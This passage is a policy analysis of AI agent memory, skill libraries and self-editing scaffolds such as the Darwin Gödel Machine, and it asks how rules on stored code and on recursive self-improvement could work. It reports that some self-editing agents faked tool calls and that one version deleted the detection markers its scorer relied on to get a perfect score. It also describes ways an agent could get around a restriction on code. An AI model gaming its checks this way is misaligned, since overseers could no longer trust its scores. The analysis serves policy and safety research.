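*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its lessons in a growing "playbook", which is included in its context. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt and a third turns them into short entries. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook without calling a model. Each entry has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful.

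The last step guards against a problem the researchers call context collapse. In an earlier design, a model rewrote the entire memory after every task. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and the agent scored 66.7%. One step later, the model had condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

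The playbook raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, from 42.4% to 59.4% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent had access to correct answers while it built that playbook. Without them, it still scored 57.2%, because it could see whether its code ran. When the agent had neither kind of feedback, the playbook could lower scores. In one such case, accuracy at labelling items in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent updated its playbook as it worked.

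### What happens when the agent uses the memory

A legal line between notes and code is better based on what happens when the agent uses a file. It can't depend on what the file looks like, because Voyager's programs and ReasoningBank's lessons are both text.

Stored code is run by an interpreter, software that carries out the code's instructions without needing a model. Given the same inputs and environment, the code normally does the same thing each time. If the firm cancelled its subscription to the model, the script in version (b) could still send invoices every night, but the note in version (a) would have no effect, because a model has to read a note and act on it.

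In the notation used earlier, a note c affects the action only through p(a | s, c), the model's response to the note in situation s. The model can misread the note, overlook it or decide that it doesn't apply. With a stored program, the model chooses only whether to run it and with what inputs. While the program runs, the action is f(s), where f is the function the program computes, and doesn't depend on p.

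A note's effect depends on how the model reads it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered agents' stored material to test whether the agents relied on it. They reliably depended on full records of past attempts but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms of memory using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena. The agent succeeded on 32.7% of tasks with no stored skills, 36.3% with skills written as text and 40.4% with skills written as programs. Programs also reduced the average number of steps from 5.6 to 5.0, because one call could replace several clicks, while text skills increased it to 5.9.

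A program can be tested before the agent saves it. The researchers' system rewrote each successful attempt to use the new program and ran the task again. Before the rerun, it removed any steps after the last call to the program, so that a correct final answer left over from the original attempt couldn't hide a fault. The system saved new programs after 15.6% of attempts, while the text system added new skills after 31.4%. When the researchers converted the tested programs back into text and gave the agent only the text, success reached 39.0%, close to the result with programs the agent could run. Most of the advantage of code in this experiment therefore came from testing the programs before saving them.

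### Cases near the line

Some stored instructions can work almost like a program, for example if the invoice agent saves twelve numbered steps for the portal and the model follows them exactly every time. By the test above, these steps are still a note, because nothing happens until a model reads them.

*WebXSkill* shows how small the difference between notes and code can be. The researchers offered each skill in two ways: as a program that the scaffold ran automatically, and as steps that the model carried out itself. A model given the steps could also see the code but couldn't run it. With GPT-5, the agent solved 69.5% of 154 WebArena tasks with programs and 68.8% with steps, a difference of one task. It solved 59.7% with no skills. Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model, did better with steps (53.9%) than with programs (48.7%) because it was bad at recovering when a program failed halfway. The steps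 also worked on websites other than the ones they came from.

Instructions can become code without any change to their wording if the scaffold enforces them. Jiang and colleagues describe workflows that an agent cannot skip or reorder, such as one that makes it write tests before it writes a program. The steps may be in plain English, but software enforces them. A stored list of tool calls that the scaffold replays should also count as code, even though it may look like a table of settings, because it runs without the model.

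A note that contains a command is harder to classify. Suppose the invoice agent's note ends with a command that sends all waiting drafts, ready to paste into a command window. The file does nothing by itself, and the command runs only if the model copies it into a tool. But any script could be stored this way, as a quotation inside a note. The playbooks of Zhang and colleagues already mix written advice with code that the agent can use unchanged.

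Whether such a line works as code depends on the tools the scaffold provides. In one experiment, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues placed tested programs in the agent's memory for reference only. The model often tried to call them anyway and failed, because the scaffold offered no way to run them. If the scaffold had included a command tool, the same text could have worked. A rule about code in memory would therefore have to cover how stored code gets run, including cases where the model reads it and passes it to a tool that runs it.

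Skill folders like those in Memento-Skills combine written notes and code by design. Li classes SKILL.md packages as executable only when they come with code or a connection to outside tools. Applying the stricter rule only to the scripts in a folder could miss important changes, because the text beside them may determine what the scripts do. If SKILL.md tells the agent to send invoices under €500 without asking and the agent raises the limit to €50,000, the script stays the same but its effect on the firm is very different. Jiang and colleagues also note that when the text and code in a package conflict, the agent has to decide which to follow. Treating the whole folder as code whenever any part of it can run would be safer, but it would put many ordinary skill packages under the stricter rule.

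A program can also call a model. The invoice script might loop through a folder of orders, use a model to choose the tax rate for each and submit the results. It won't necessarily do the same thing each time, and it can't finish without the model, so on a literal reading it fails both parts of the definition of code. But the program controls when the model runs, what input it gets and what happens to its output. This makes it effectively a small scaffold that the agent has written for itself, and exempting it would make little sense if the rule covered simpler scripts. The definition should therefore cover anything with a stored part that acts by running, even if other parts depend on a model.

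An agent can also store code only to check its written notes. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) pairs each written skill with machine-checkable conditions, such as steps the agent must take or actions it must avoid. If an attempt meets the conditions but the task fails, or violates them but the task succeeds, the system proposes a revision. It accepts the revision only if the new conditions predict past results at least as well as the old ones. The system trains the model alongside the skill library, but the same checks could be used with a frozen model. A strictly applied ban on stored code would prohibit these checks but still allow the agent to use the written skills without them.

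### Exempting notes and restricting code

The best argument for treating code more strictly than written notes is that tested code can be more reliable over long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model carries out each step of a written procedure correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 20-step procedure 82% of the time but a 200-step procedure only 13% of the time. A program that has passed its tests doesn't accumulate errors in this way, and the agent can use it as a single step in a longer program. Real models often notice and correct their mistakes, so the gap is smaller in practice. Still, programs that call other programs offer a clear way for small gains to add up to large ones (premise 7), and Voyager's one diamond run is at least consistent with this.

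Replacing a note with code also removes a chance for the model to stop. A model following a note looks at the page before each action, so it may notice that an invoice has two extra zeros or refuse to do something harmful. A script submits whatever it receives unless it includes a check. It can do this thousands of times overnight, and monitoring that relies on reading the model's reasoning can't check these actions, because the model doesn't reason about each one.

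However, a ban that exempted notes would still allow much of the learning. ReasoningBank's lessons contained no programs but raised scores on WebArena by about 5 to 8 percentage points, and GPT-5 did about as well with written steps as with automatic programs. If a ban is meant to stop agents from improving unsupervised, these results suggest that restricting only code would slow that improvement much less than the ban's supporters might hope.

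The restriction would also be easy to get around. An agent that may keep notes and run new code could save a precise description of its script, delete the script and rewrite it the next morning. Rewriting it would take some computing time and introduce a few new bugs. To prevent this, a regulator would have to stop the agent from running any code it writes, which would end coding agents. The restriction is hard to apply to coding agents even when they aren't trying to evade it, because their job is to produce programs that last. A helper script that an agent adds to a customer's project and uses again a week later is both the customer's property and the agent's memory.

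Finally, the exemption could push developers towards the form of memory that is harder to test. Jiang and colleagues note that conventional software tests work on code but not on instructions in ordinary language, whose effect depends on how a model interprets them. The experiments by Wang, Gandhi and colleagues show what testing is worth, and a company that wanted to avoid the rules on code would have less reason to do it. (Whether people can review either form well enough to catch a dangerous entry is a separate question.)

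These objections are stronger against a ban on storing code than against a condition on running it. Under such a condition, an agent could save any text, but its scaffold would not run code saved in an earlier session until the code had passed a test or a person had approved it. An inspector could look for that check in the scaffold without deciding whether each file is a note or a program. The agent could still rewrite a script from a note, so the condition would also have to cover new code wherever a mistake could do serious damage, such as in payments. The condition would restrict what the agent can do unattended without limiting how much it learns.

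## How much capability stored experience adds

Premise 2 in the case for an exemption is that learning outside the weights brings only modest gains and no new kinds of ability. Results from 2026 tests vary widely. In one, agents that wrote their own skills scored up to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with none. In another, a learned skill library raised a model's score by more than 60 points.

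### Three kinds of improvement

A higher score can mean that the invoice agent has become more reliable on the portal it already knows, or that it does better on a portal it has never seen because part of what it learned carries over. It can also mean that the agent now completes a task it could never have completed without its memory, however often it tried. This last gain expands what the system can do, and it matters most for a ban meant to keep AI systems from gaining dangerous abilities.

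A higher average score can mean either that memory made an agent more reliable at tasks it could already do or that it enabled the agent to do new ones. Suppose an agent completes a task 20% of the time without memory and 60% of the time with a note. If it could make five independent attempts and tell which one had worked, it would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time without the note. If its success rate without the note were 0%, extra attempts wouldn't help, and the note would have added a new ability.

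### Writing skills before the work or after it

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 87 tasks in eight fields with skills that people wrote for each kind of work. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, and used software to check the results. The skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. An ordinary user would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

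Agents did worse when they wrote the skills themselves. Jiang and colleagues quote an average loss of 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark. The current version reports larger losses for the three combinations tested: 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

However, these agents had no experience to learn from. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote the skills, under instructions not to solve the task. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The first agent never found out whether its skills worked, so the result shows how well a model can write skills in advance but provides little evidence of how well it learns from experience.

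Often the manual went unread. In 10 of 12 attempts that the researchers examined from the Codex and Gemini agents, the agent never mentioned the skills. In another case, a skill wrongly insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres. The agent trusted it and reported a mass that was out by a factor of a thousand. (The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task itself may have been ambiguous.)

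*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written in advance with skills revised after testing on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna throughout. The model scored 45.5% with no skills, 42.9% with skills it had written in advance and 56.4% with human-written skills. It scored 60.7% when the agent tried out each skill, studied the failures and proposed up to four revised versions, which a separate reviewer checked.

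The agent's instructions for revising skills were also stored as a skill, and the agent had improved them by the same method. With the original instructions it scored 55.9%, so the improved instructions added 4.8 points. This is a small amount of recursive self-improvement in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and it happened without any change to the weights.

Learning from a long series of different tasks also helps. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks ran from easy to hard, ordered so that early ones could prepare the agent for later ones. After each task, the agent saw an evaluator's feedback and could add or revise skills. The researchers compared this agent with one whose memory they wiped before every task.

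Learning in sequence raised the score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks on which both agents produced a valid answer. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, an improvement of about 17%. Some of this gain may come from learning what the evaluator wanted. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that required an exact answer, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones, which suggests that it had partly learned the expected format.

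Across two models and three fields, agents that started fresh scored 0.469 on average, while agents that kept their past work and feedback in context scored 0.585. Adding a skill library to this made almost no difference, with an average score of 0.582. A rule that restricted skill libraries but allowed long contexts would have left the gain from retained context intact.

### Checking, upkeep and the strength of the model

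Agents with a reliable way to tell good skills from bad ones report the largest gains. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that gives each skill a usefulness score u and updates it after use:

u ← (1 − α)u + αr

Here r is the average result on the tasks where the agent used the skill, and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, controls how quickly the score changes. If a skill has a score of 0.5 and the tasks where it was used average 0.9, its score rises to 0.66. The system favours skills with high scores and retires those that keep failing. It adopts a changed library only if the agent does better with it on a separate set of tasks.

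With this system, Claude Opus 4.6's score on SkillsBench rose from 31.5% to 50.7%. A human-written document raised it only to 36.3%, but this was one document for the whole benchmark, a much weaker aid than the task-specific skills of Li and colleagues.

On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the skills improved performance only with the separate check in place. The full system scored about 57%. Without the check it scored 42.5%, slightly below the model's 44.3% with no skills. Letting retired skills return under the same name lowered the full system's score to 50.4%.

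Keeping old versions of the library also helps. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves every version and can return to an earlier one to try a different path. The system beat the alternatives in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. The best final library always came from one of these side paths rather than the main line of successive updates.

These methods need tasks with a clear result. A spreadsheet task has a right answer, and a sent invoice appears in the list of sent invoices, but it may take years to learn whether a legal strategy worked. This limit gives regulators little reassurance, because some dangerous skills also give very clear feedback. For example, an agent trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether it got in.

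The methods also benefit from an environment that doesn't change. SkillsBench runs each attempt in a fresh copy of the same software, whereas the "Release" button on a real portal might move and break the agent's script. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries in which the share of faulty skills rose with size. As the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, the success rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one search method but rose from 42.7% to 49.0% with another that followed links between related skills.

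Stronger models write better skills. When Hu and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-30B build its own skill library, the model's score for partly completed SkillsBench tasks rose from 16.4% to 20.5%. With a library built by Opus 4.6, the score reached 31.3%. In ContinualSkillBench, the older GPT-4o collected more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Stronger models don't always gain more from skills, though, because they may already know what a skill contains. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a test on software projects, found that skills helped when they supplied a step the agent would otherwise have left out.

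Small gains may be noise. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a study of web development, scores varied by about 4 points between repeated runs, roughly as much as the skills changed them. Learning can also look more valuable than it is if the agent that learns uses more computing time. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the advantage of web agents that learned as they worked could disappear once an ordinary agent was allowed 15 steps instead of 10.

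### When the library grows

If large libraries made agents worse, this kind of learning would limit itself and pose less of a problem for a ban. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, found that expanding a library to 202 skills lowered success by 21 percentage points. They tested two Claude models on SkillsBench tasks and kept only the 38 task-model pairs in which a skill had helped by at least 4 points.

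The study compared a crowded library with one that held only the helpful skills, not with an agent that had no skills. If, to use invented figures, an agent succeeds 30% of the time with no skills and 65% of the time with exactly the right one, a drop of 21 points would leave it at 44%, still well above 30%. The study shows that a library loses part of its value when it is crowded, but not that agents would do better without one.

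The researchers estimate that 14 of the 21 points were lost because the agent picked a wrong skill or failed to pick a needed one. They could not distinguish the effect of the longer context from zero. In a task that involved counting coins in a Super Mario video, the agent picked a skill for extracting video frames in all 26 attempts. That skill's description seemed to fit the task better than the right skill's did.

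Other studies disagree about how large a skill library can get before performance falls. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance fell when the library went from one skill to ten and then changed little up to 30, mostly because the models used no skill at all. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites a test in which selection accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 32 skills but fell to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The agent in *Memento-Skills* reached a similar size unaided, building up 235 skills.

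Better search software can raise the limit. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), a search that followed dependencies between skills did slightly worse than loading the whole library at 200 skills, but clearly better at 1,000 and 2,000. The drop at 202 skills therefore seems to be a fault in how current agents search, and a regulator shouldn't count on it to last.

### New tasks and a higher ceiling

*SE-GoS* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately. The system builds on Graph-of-Skills, which stores links between skills and follows them when it searches. After a round of tasks, SE-GoS strengthens the links to skills that agents used successfully and weakens similarity links to skills that searches kept returning but agents didn't use. It also rewrites the search descriptions of skills that agents used but the search had ranked too low. The model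 and the skills themselves stay the same, so only the search probability μ changes in the equation for the invoice agent.

One round of learning from experience raised the average SkillsBench score from 52.4% to 59.4% on the same tasks the experience came from. When the system learned from 50 tasks and was tested on others, the score rose from 52.9% to 58.3%, so much of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Further rounds brought no more gains, and the score eventually fell.

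These "new" tasks came from the same benchmark and drew on the same skill library. Hu and colleagues also tested SELM on unseen tasks, but only within each benchmark, and left transfer between benchmarks for later work. None of these results shows that experience in one field, such as spreadsheets, makes an agent better in another, such as law.

The clearest evidence of a higher ceiling comes from skills that people wrote. On an intrusion-detection task in SkillsBench, all 54 attempts by the 18 combinations failed without skills, while 81.5% succeeded with the human-written skill. Success at analysing investment funds' official filings rose from zero to 68.5% when a skill explained where to find the filings and how to compare them. The models could evidently carry out each step but lacked a fact or a procedure. The stored text supplied it, so Premise 2 is wrong about memory of this quality.

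It is less certain whether agents can find such missing pieces themselves. In *Skill∞*, the agent's own skills beat the human-written ones on average, which suggests that it found some of them, but an average can't show how many of the newly solved tasks had been out of reach before. Voyager's single diamond run in Minecraft is weak evidence that agents can find them. However, Qwen3-30B never fully completed a SkillsBench task in the main SELM comparison, with or without learned skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills work best as guides to a procedure and can fail on tasks where the agent has to rethink the problem.

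### The same model in different scaffolds

An older way to measure such gains is by how much extra training would have produced them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If an improvement made after training raises a model's score to what it would have been with k times the training compute, the gain is k. They estimated a gain of more than 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed, and more than 20 for some.

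These estimates came from published results, not new experiments. They also included some techniques that retrain the model, so they don't measure the effect of memory alone. Still, they show why limiting training compute is a weak control on its own. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold reported for the Sanders-Casar bill. If it gained the equivalent of five times its training compute on some task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

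SkillsBench offers a more recent comparison, though it doesn't convert scores into compute. MiniMax M2.7 with human-written skills scored 34.9%, ahead of the newer MiniMax M3 without them (29.7%). The benchmark also tested three models in two scaffolds each:

| Model | Scaffold | Success without skills | Success with human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
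| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |

For Gemini and Opus, the scaffold made little difference when the agent had no skills, but a difference of about 8 points when it did. Hu and colleagues found a much larger interaction on SpreadsheetBench. Without a scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 44.3% with no skills and 56.8% with a learned library. In Claude Code, it scored 19.7% with no skills and 81.5% with a learned library. People designed these scaffolds, whereas agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own.

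### Testing an agent whose memory keeps growing

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply to an AI system. Suppose a developer tests an agent with weights θ and memory M₀ before release, and its score S(θ, M₀) is below the threshold. After release, the weights stay the same but the memory changes to M₁, M₂ and so on. The test is a reliable guide only if no memory the agent is likely to acquire would take its score over the threshold.

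The developer could leave a safety margin, but its size is hard to choose. In SkillsBench, human-written skills added 16.6 points on average but more than 80 on the intrusion-detection task. A margin based on the average would be too small to cover a large jump in one narrow and dangerous skill.

Testing with a good skill library would be more informative than testing with an empty one. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code without skills would have concluded that it was bad at spreadsheets. But testers can't try every library. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections and partner catalogues, and an agent can also write its own.

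Zhang suggests judging a growing library as a procedure instead of a snapshot. For a threshold test, this would mean letting several copies of the agent practise for a set time on tasks related to the dangerous skill, then measuring how far they get. The tester would have to record the best score along the way, since the SE-GoS results show that an agent can peak early and then decline. Its operator could then restore the version from the peak. Such a test gives a reasonable estimate of what the agent can do after that amount and kind of practice, but the results of a year of real use could differ.

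A regulator could require retesting as an agent's memory changes. Testers should compare each new score with the score at release, not with the previous one. If scores vary by 4 points between repeated runs, five successive gains of 3 points could each be mistaken for noise, even though they add up to 15 points. The developer may be unable to run these tests, because a customer's agent builds its memory from private work that the developer never sees. The duty to retest would then have to fall on the company operating the agent, even if that company has never trained a model.

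## Agents that rewrite their own software without retraining

People wrote the scaffolds that made such a difference to Opus 4.6's spreadsheet scores. A coding agent can also write its own scaffold, as in version (d) of the invoice agent, because a scaffold consists of ordinary program files. If someone gives the agent a copy of its files and asks it to improve them, it can change its standing instructions, its tools or the loop that calls the model, and the changed copy can take on the next task. The model usually runs on another company's servers, where the agent can't change the weights.

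### Proofs, improvers and a fixed designer

The idea is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for realistic software, so later systems test whether a change helps.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also a piece of code, the researchers ran it on itself:

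I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

L is the language model, which stays fixed, and û measures how well an improver improves solutions to a set of test problems. With GPT-4, the scores rose over the first few rounds. An improver evolved on one puzzle also did better on others. It scored 75% on 3-SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions), while the original improver scored 21%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the results worse.

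*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) used a separate "meta agent" to design agents. The meta agent wrote each new agent as code, tested it and added it to an archive, which it consulted before writing the next one. The agents got better over time, but the meta agent itself didn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined such an archive with agents that edit themselves. Their first agent was deliberately simple, with a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work), a tool for running commands, and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. The system then repeated the following steps for 80 rounds.

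1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far. The chance of choosing a version is proportional to

   w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

   where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. A version that solves 40% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.27, while one that solves 50% and has four children gets 0.10. This steers the search towards good versions that it has not yet explored much.
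2. Propose a change. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. Edit. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the most promising children attempt a further 140.
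5. Keep or discard. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step keeps versions that look like mistakes. Two ancestors of the best agent performed worse than their parents, but the search later built better versions from them.

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same tasks.

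The changes were fairly ordinary. The agent modified its editor to show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. It also updated its code to try again when a proposed fix was empty or changed only the test files, and to produce several solutions and have a model pick the best.

### How much the self-editing added

The researchers also ran the search with parts of it switched off. The Polyglot scores here are for a 50-task subset.

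| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row, where the original agent made all the edits, is the most useful for judging self-improvement. The SWE-bench score still nearly doubled, rising 19 points. The full system gained 30 points, so letting improved agents do the editing added 11. Removing the archive eliminated almost all of the full system's gain.

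The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case of cheating in a separate experiment. The model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and fake results without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A scoring function checked the model's own text for copies of those markers. The agents couldn't see this function, but they could edit the code that wrote the markers.

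One version got a perfect score after only two edits because it had deleted the markers the scoring function looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing fake tool calls from the model's output. The agents cheated more when they could read the scoring function.

### Stronger successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent that programs well may have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates each agent by the combined results of all its descendants, according to a survey of such systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

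*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that method of selection and gave the agent better evidence for its edits. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, 24 self-edits raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel version rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley version rose to 73.3%.

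Darzi, Balija and He (2026) found smaller gains in more cautious tests, reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. They ran each search twelve times and scored the winners on tasks that had not been used to choose them. Their method predicts which edits will help before testing them. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2% on Polyglot, and GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4%. The two studies used different models and starting scaffolds, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs, and a single search can produce a very high score by luck.

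Gains from a new scaffold often carry over to other models. The SWE-bench scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, and Mendel's SWE-bench scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.0% to 75.0%. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold, which it had tested with o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about 1 point each.

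Transfer to other benchmarks is mixed too. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the Mendel scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley one lowered it to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest evolving scaffolds on cheap models and reusing them on strong ones. A developer who did this could raise a strong model's abilities without running the search on that model.

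It is still unclear whether the gains level off. Progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine slowed early when the first agent made every edit. The full system was still improving late in its 80 rounds, and its designers call it an open question whether a longer run would keep helping. The Mendel result can't settle this, because an agent that already solves 93% of a benchmark has little room to improve on it.

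### Is this self-improvement?

The case for saying yes is that the system consists of a model and a scaffold, that it changed its scaffold, and that the changed system does better both at its tasks and at changing itself.

Counting the scaffold as part of the system is reasonable, since a model alone can't open a file or run a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% solely because of a change in the scaffold. The scaffold can drive a different model, but that isn't a reason to treat it as only a tool, since the model can also run in a different scaffold.

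It is less clear that the system changed *itself*. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent edits a copy of itself and the copy becomes a separate agent, so the family of agents improves without any version in the archive changing. People wrote the software that picks parents, runs tests and decides what to keep, and the agents can't edit it. A ban on systems that "modify themselves" would therefore fit an invoice agent that overwrites its own files better than it fits the best-known self-improving system in research. Drafters could avoid this by also covering new agents that a system creates, as the IDAIS red line does for new AI systems of similar abilities.

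There is good evidence that the changed system does better at its tasks, since the gains hold on tasks that the search never used. The size of the gains depends on the starting point. Part of the rise from 20% to 50% came from repairing an obvious fault in the starting agent, whose editor could only overwrite whole files.

The last claim, that the system gets better at changing itself, matters most because it would allow improvements to build on each other. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence for it. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. This makes sense because editing an agent is a programming task, and these agents had become better programmers. But Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

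In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly. Each of their agents has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The researchers first let agents evolve on two jobs, judging research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 rounds to build a better agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured how much the best new agent's test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded the starting agent's.

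| What the researchers moved to the new job | Median improvement after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original agent) | 0.00 |
| Agent evolved with the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, adapted to the first two jobs | 0.00 |
| Whole hyperagent | 0.63 |
| Hyperagent's rewriting part only | 0.62 |
| Hyperagent's task part only | 0.10 |

The evolved software had therefore become better at producing software in a field it had not practised, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The figure of 0.63 somewhat overstates the improvement, because the original agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. But the original rewriting part usually failed to fix even this formatting error in 50 rounds.

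There is much less evidence that such gains compound. When agents could rewrite every part of themselves for 200 rounds, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experience gave the first group a head start but no clear final advantage. The researchers themselves think they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

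The hyperagents also built memory for themselves. One created a log of scores across versions and a store of notes on which version had judged papers too harshly and which changes to combine next. An agent allowed to edit its scaffold can therefore add a memory store that its developer left out. This would be one way around a law that regulated memory but did not cover scaffold edits.

### Does the fixed model set a ceiling?

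A sceptic can still say that the model limits what the agent can become. Rewriting the scaffold can't raise the agent's score above the best that any scaffold could get from the same model weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes its system as "inherently limited" by the underlying model. STOP's failure with weaker models suggests a similar limit, and Liu and colleagues found that better evidence helps only when the model can work out why an attempt failed.

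Nobody knows how high the ceiling is, which weakens this reply. Qwen scored 50.8% in its first scaffold, and nobody could have predicted from that score that another scaffold would bring it to 93.3%. The ceiling also rises whenever the operator switches to a stronger model and keeps the evolved scaffold.

A scaffold can also give an agent abilities that its model lacks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that freezing the model does not by itself fix an agent's resources if the environment supplies further information. For example, an agent with a calculator isn't limited by its model's arithmetic. If the scaffold calls a stronger model or trains a small one, the frozen model no longer limits the agent's abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers left training out because of its cost, but they expect such agents could rewrite their own training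 scripts.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the size of future gains. The same designers note that newer models need less help from their scaffolds on current programming benchmarks, so today's improvements may shrink as models absorb them. For a ban, though, it matters more whether an agent's abilities would stop improving before they reach the level the ban is meant to prevent, and keeping the model fixed does not ensure that they would.

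### Narrower definitions

Some researchers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement", at least in its full sense, for changes to the model. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet".

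The Darwin Gödel Machine does not meet Anthropic's definition because people trained the model that each new agent runs on and designed the search. Anthropic's own work does not meet it either, because people still choose most of the goals. This is true even though Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI that helps speed up AI research, which would include Anthropic's present work. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

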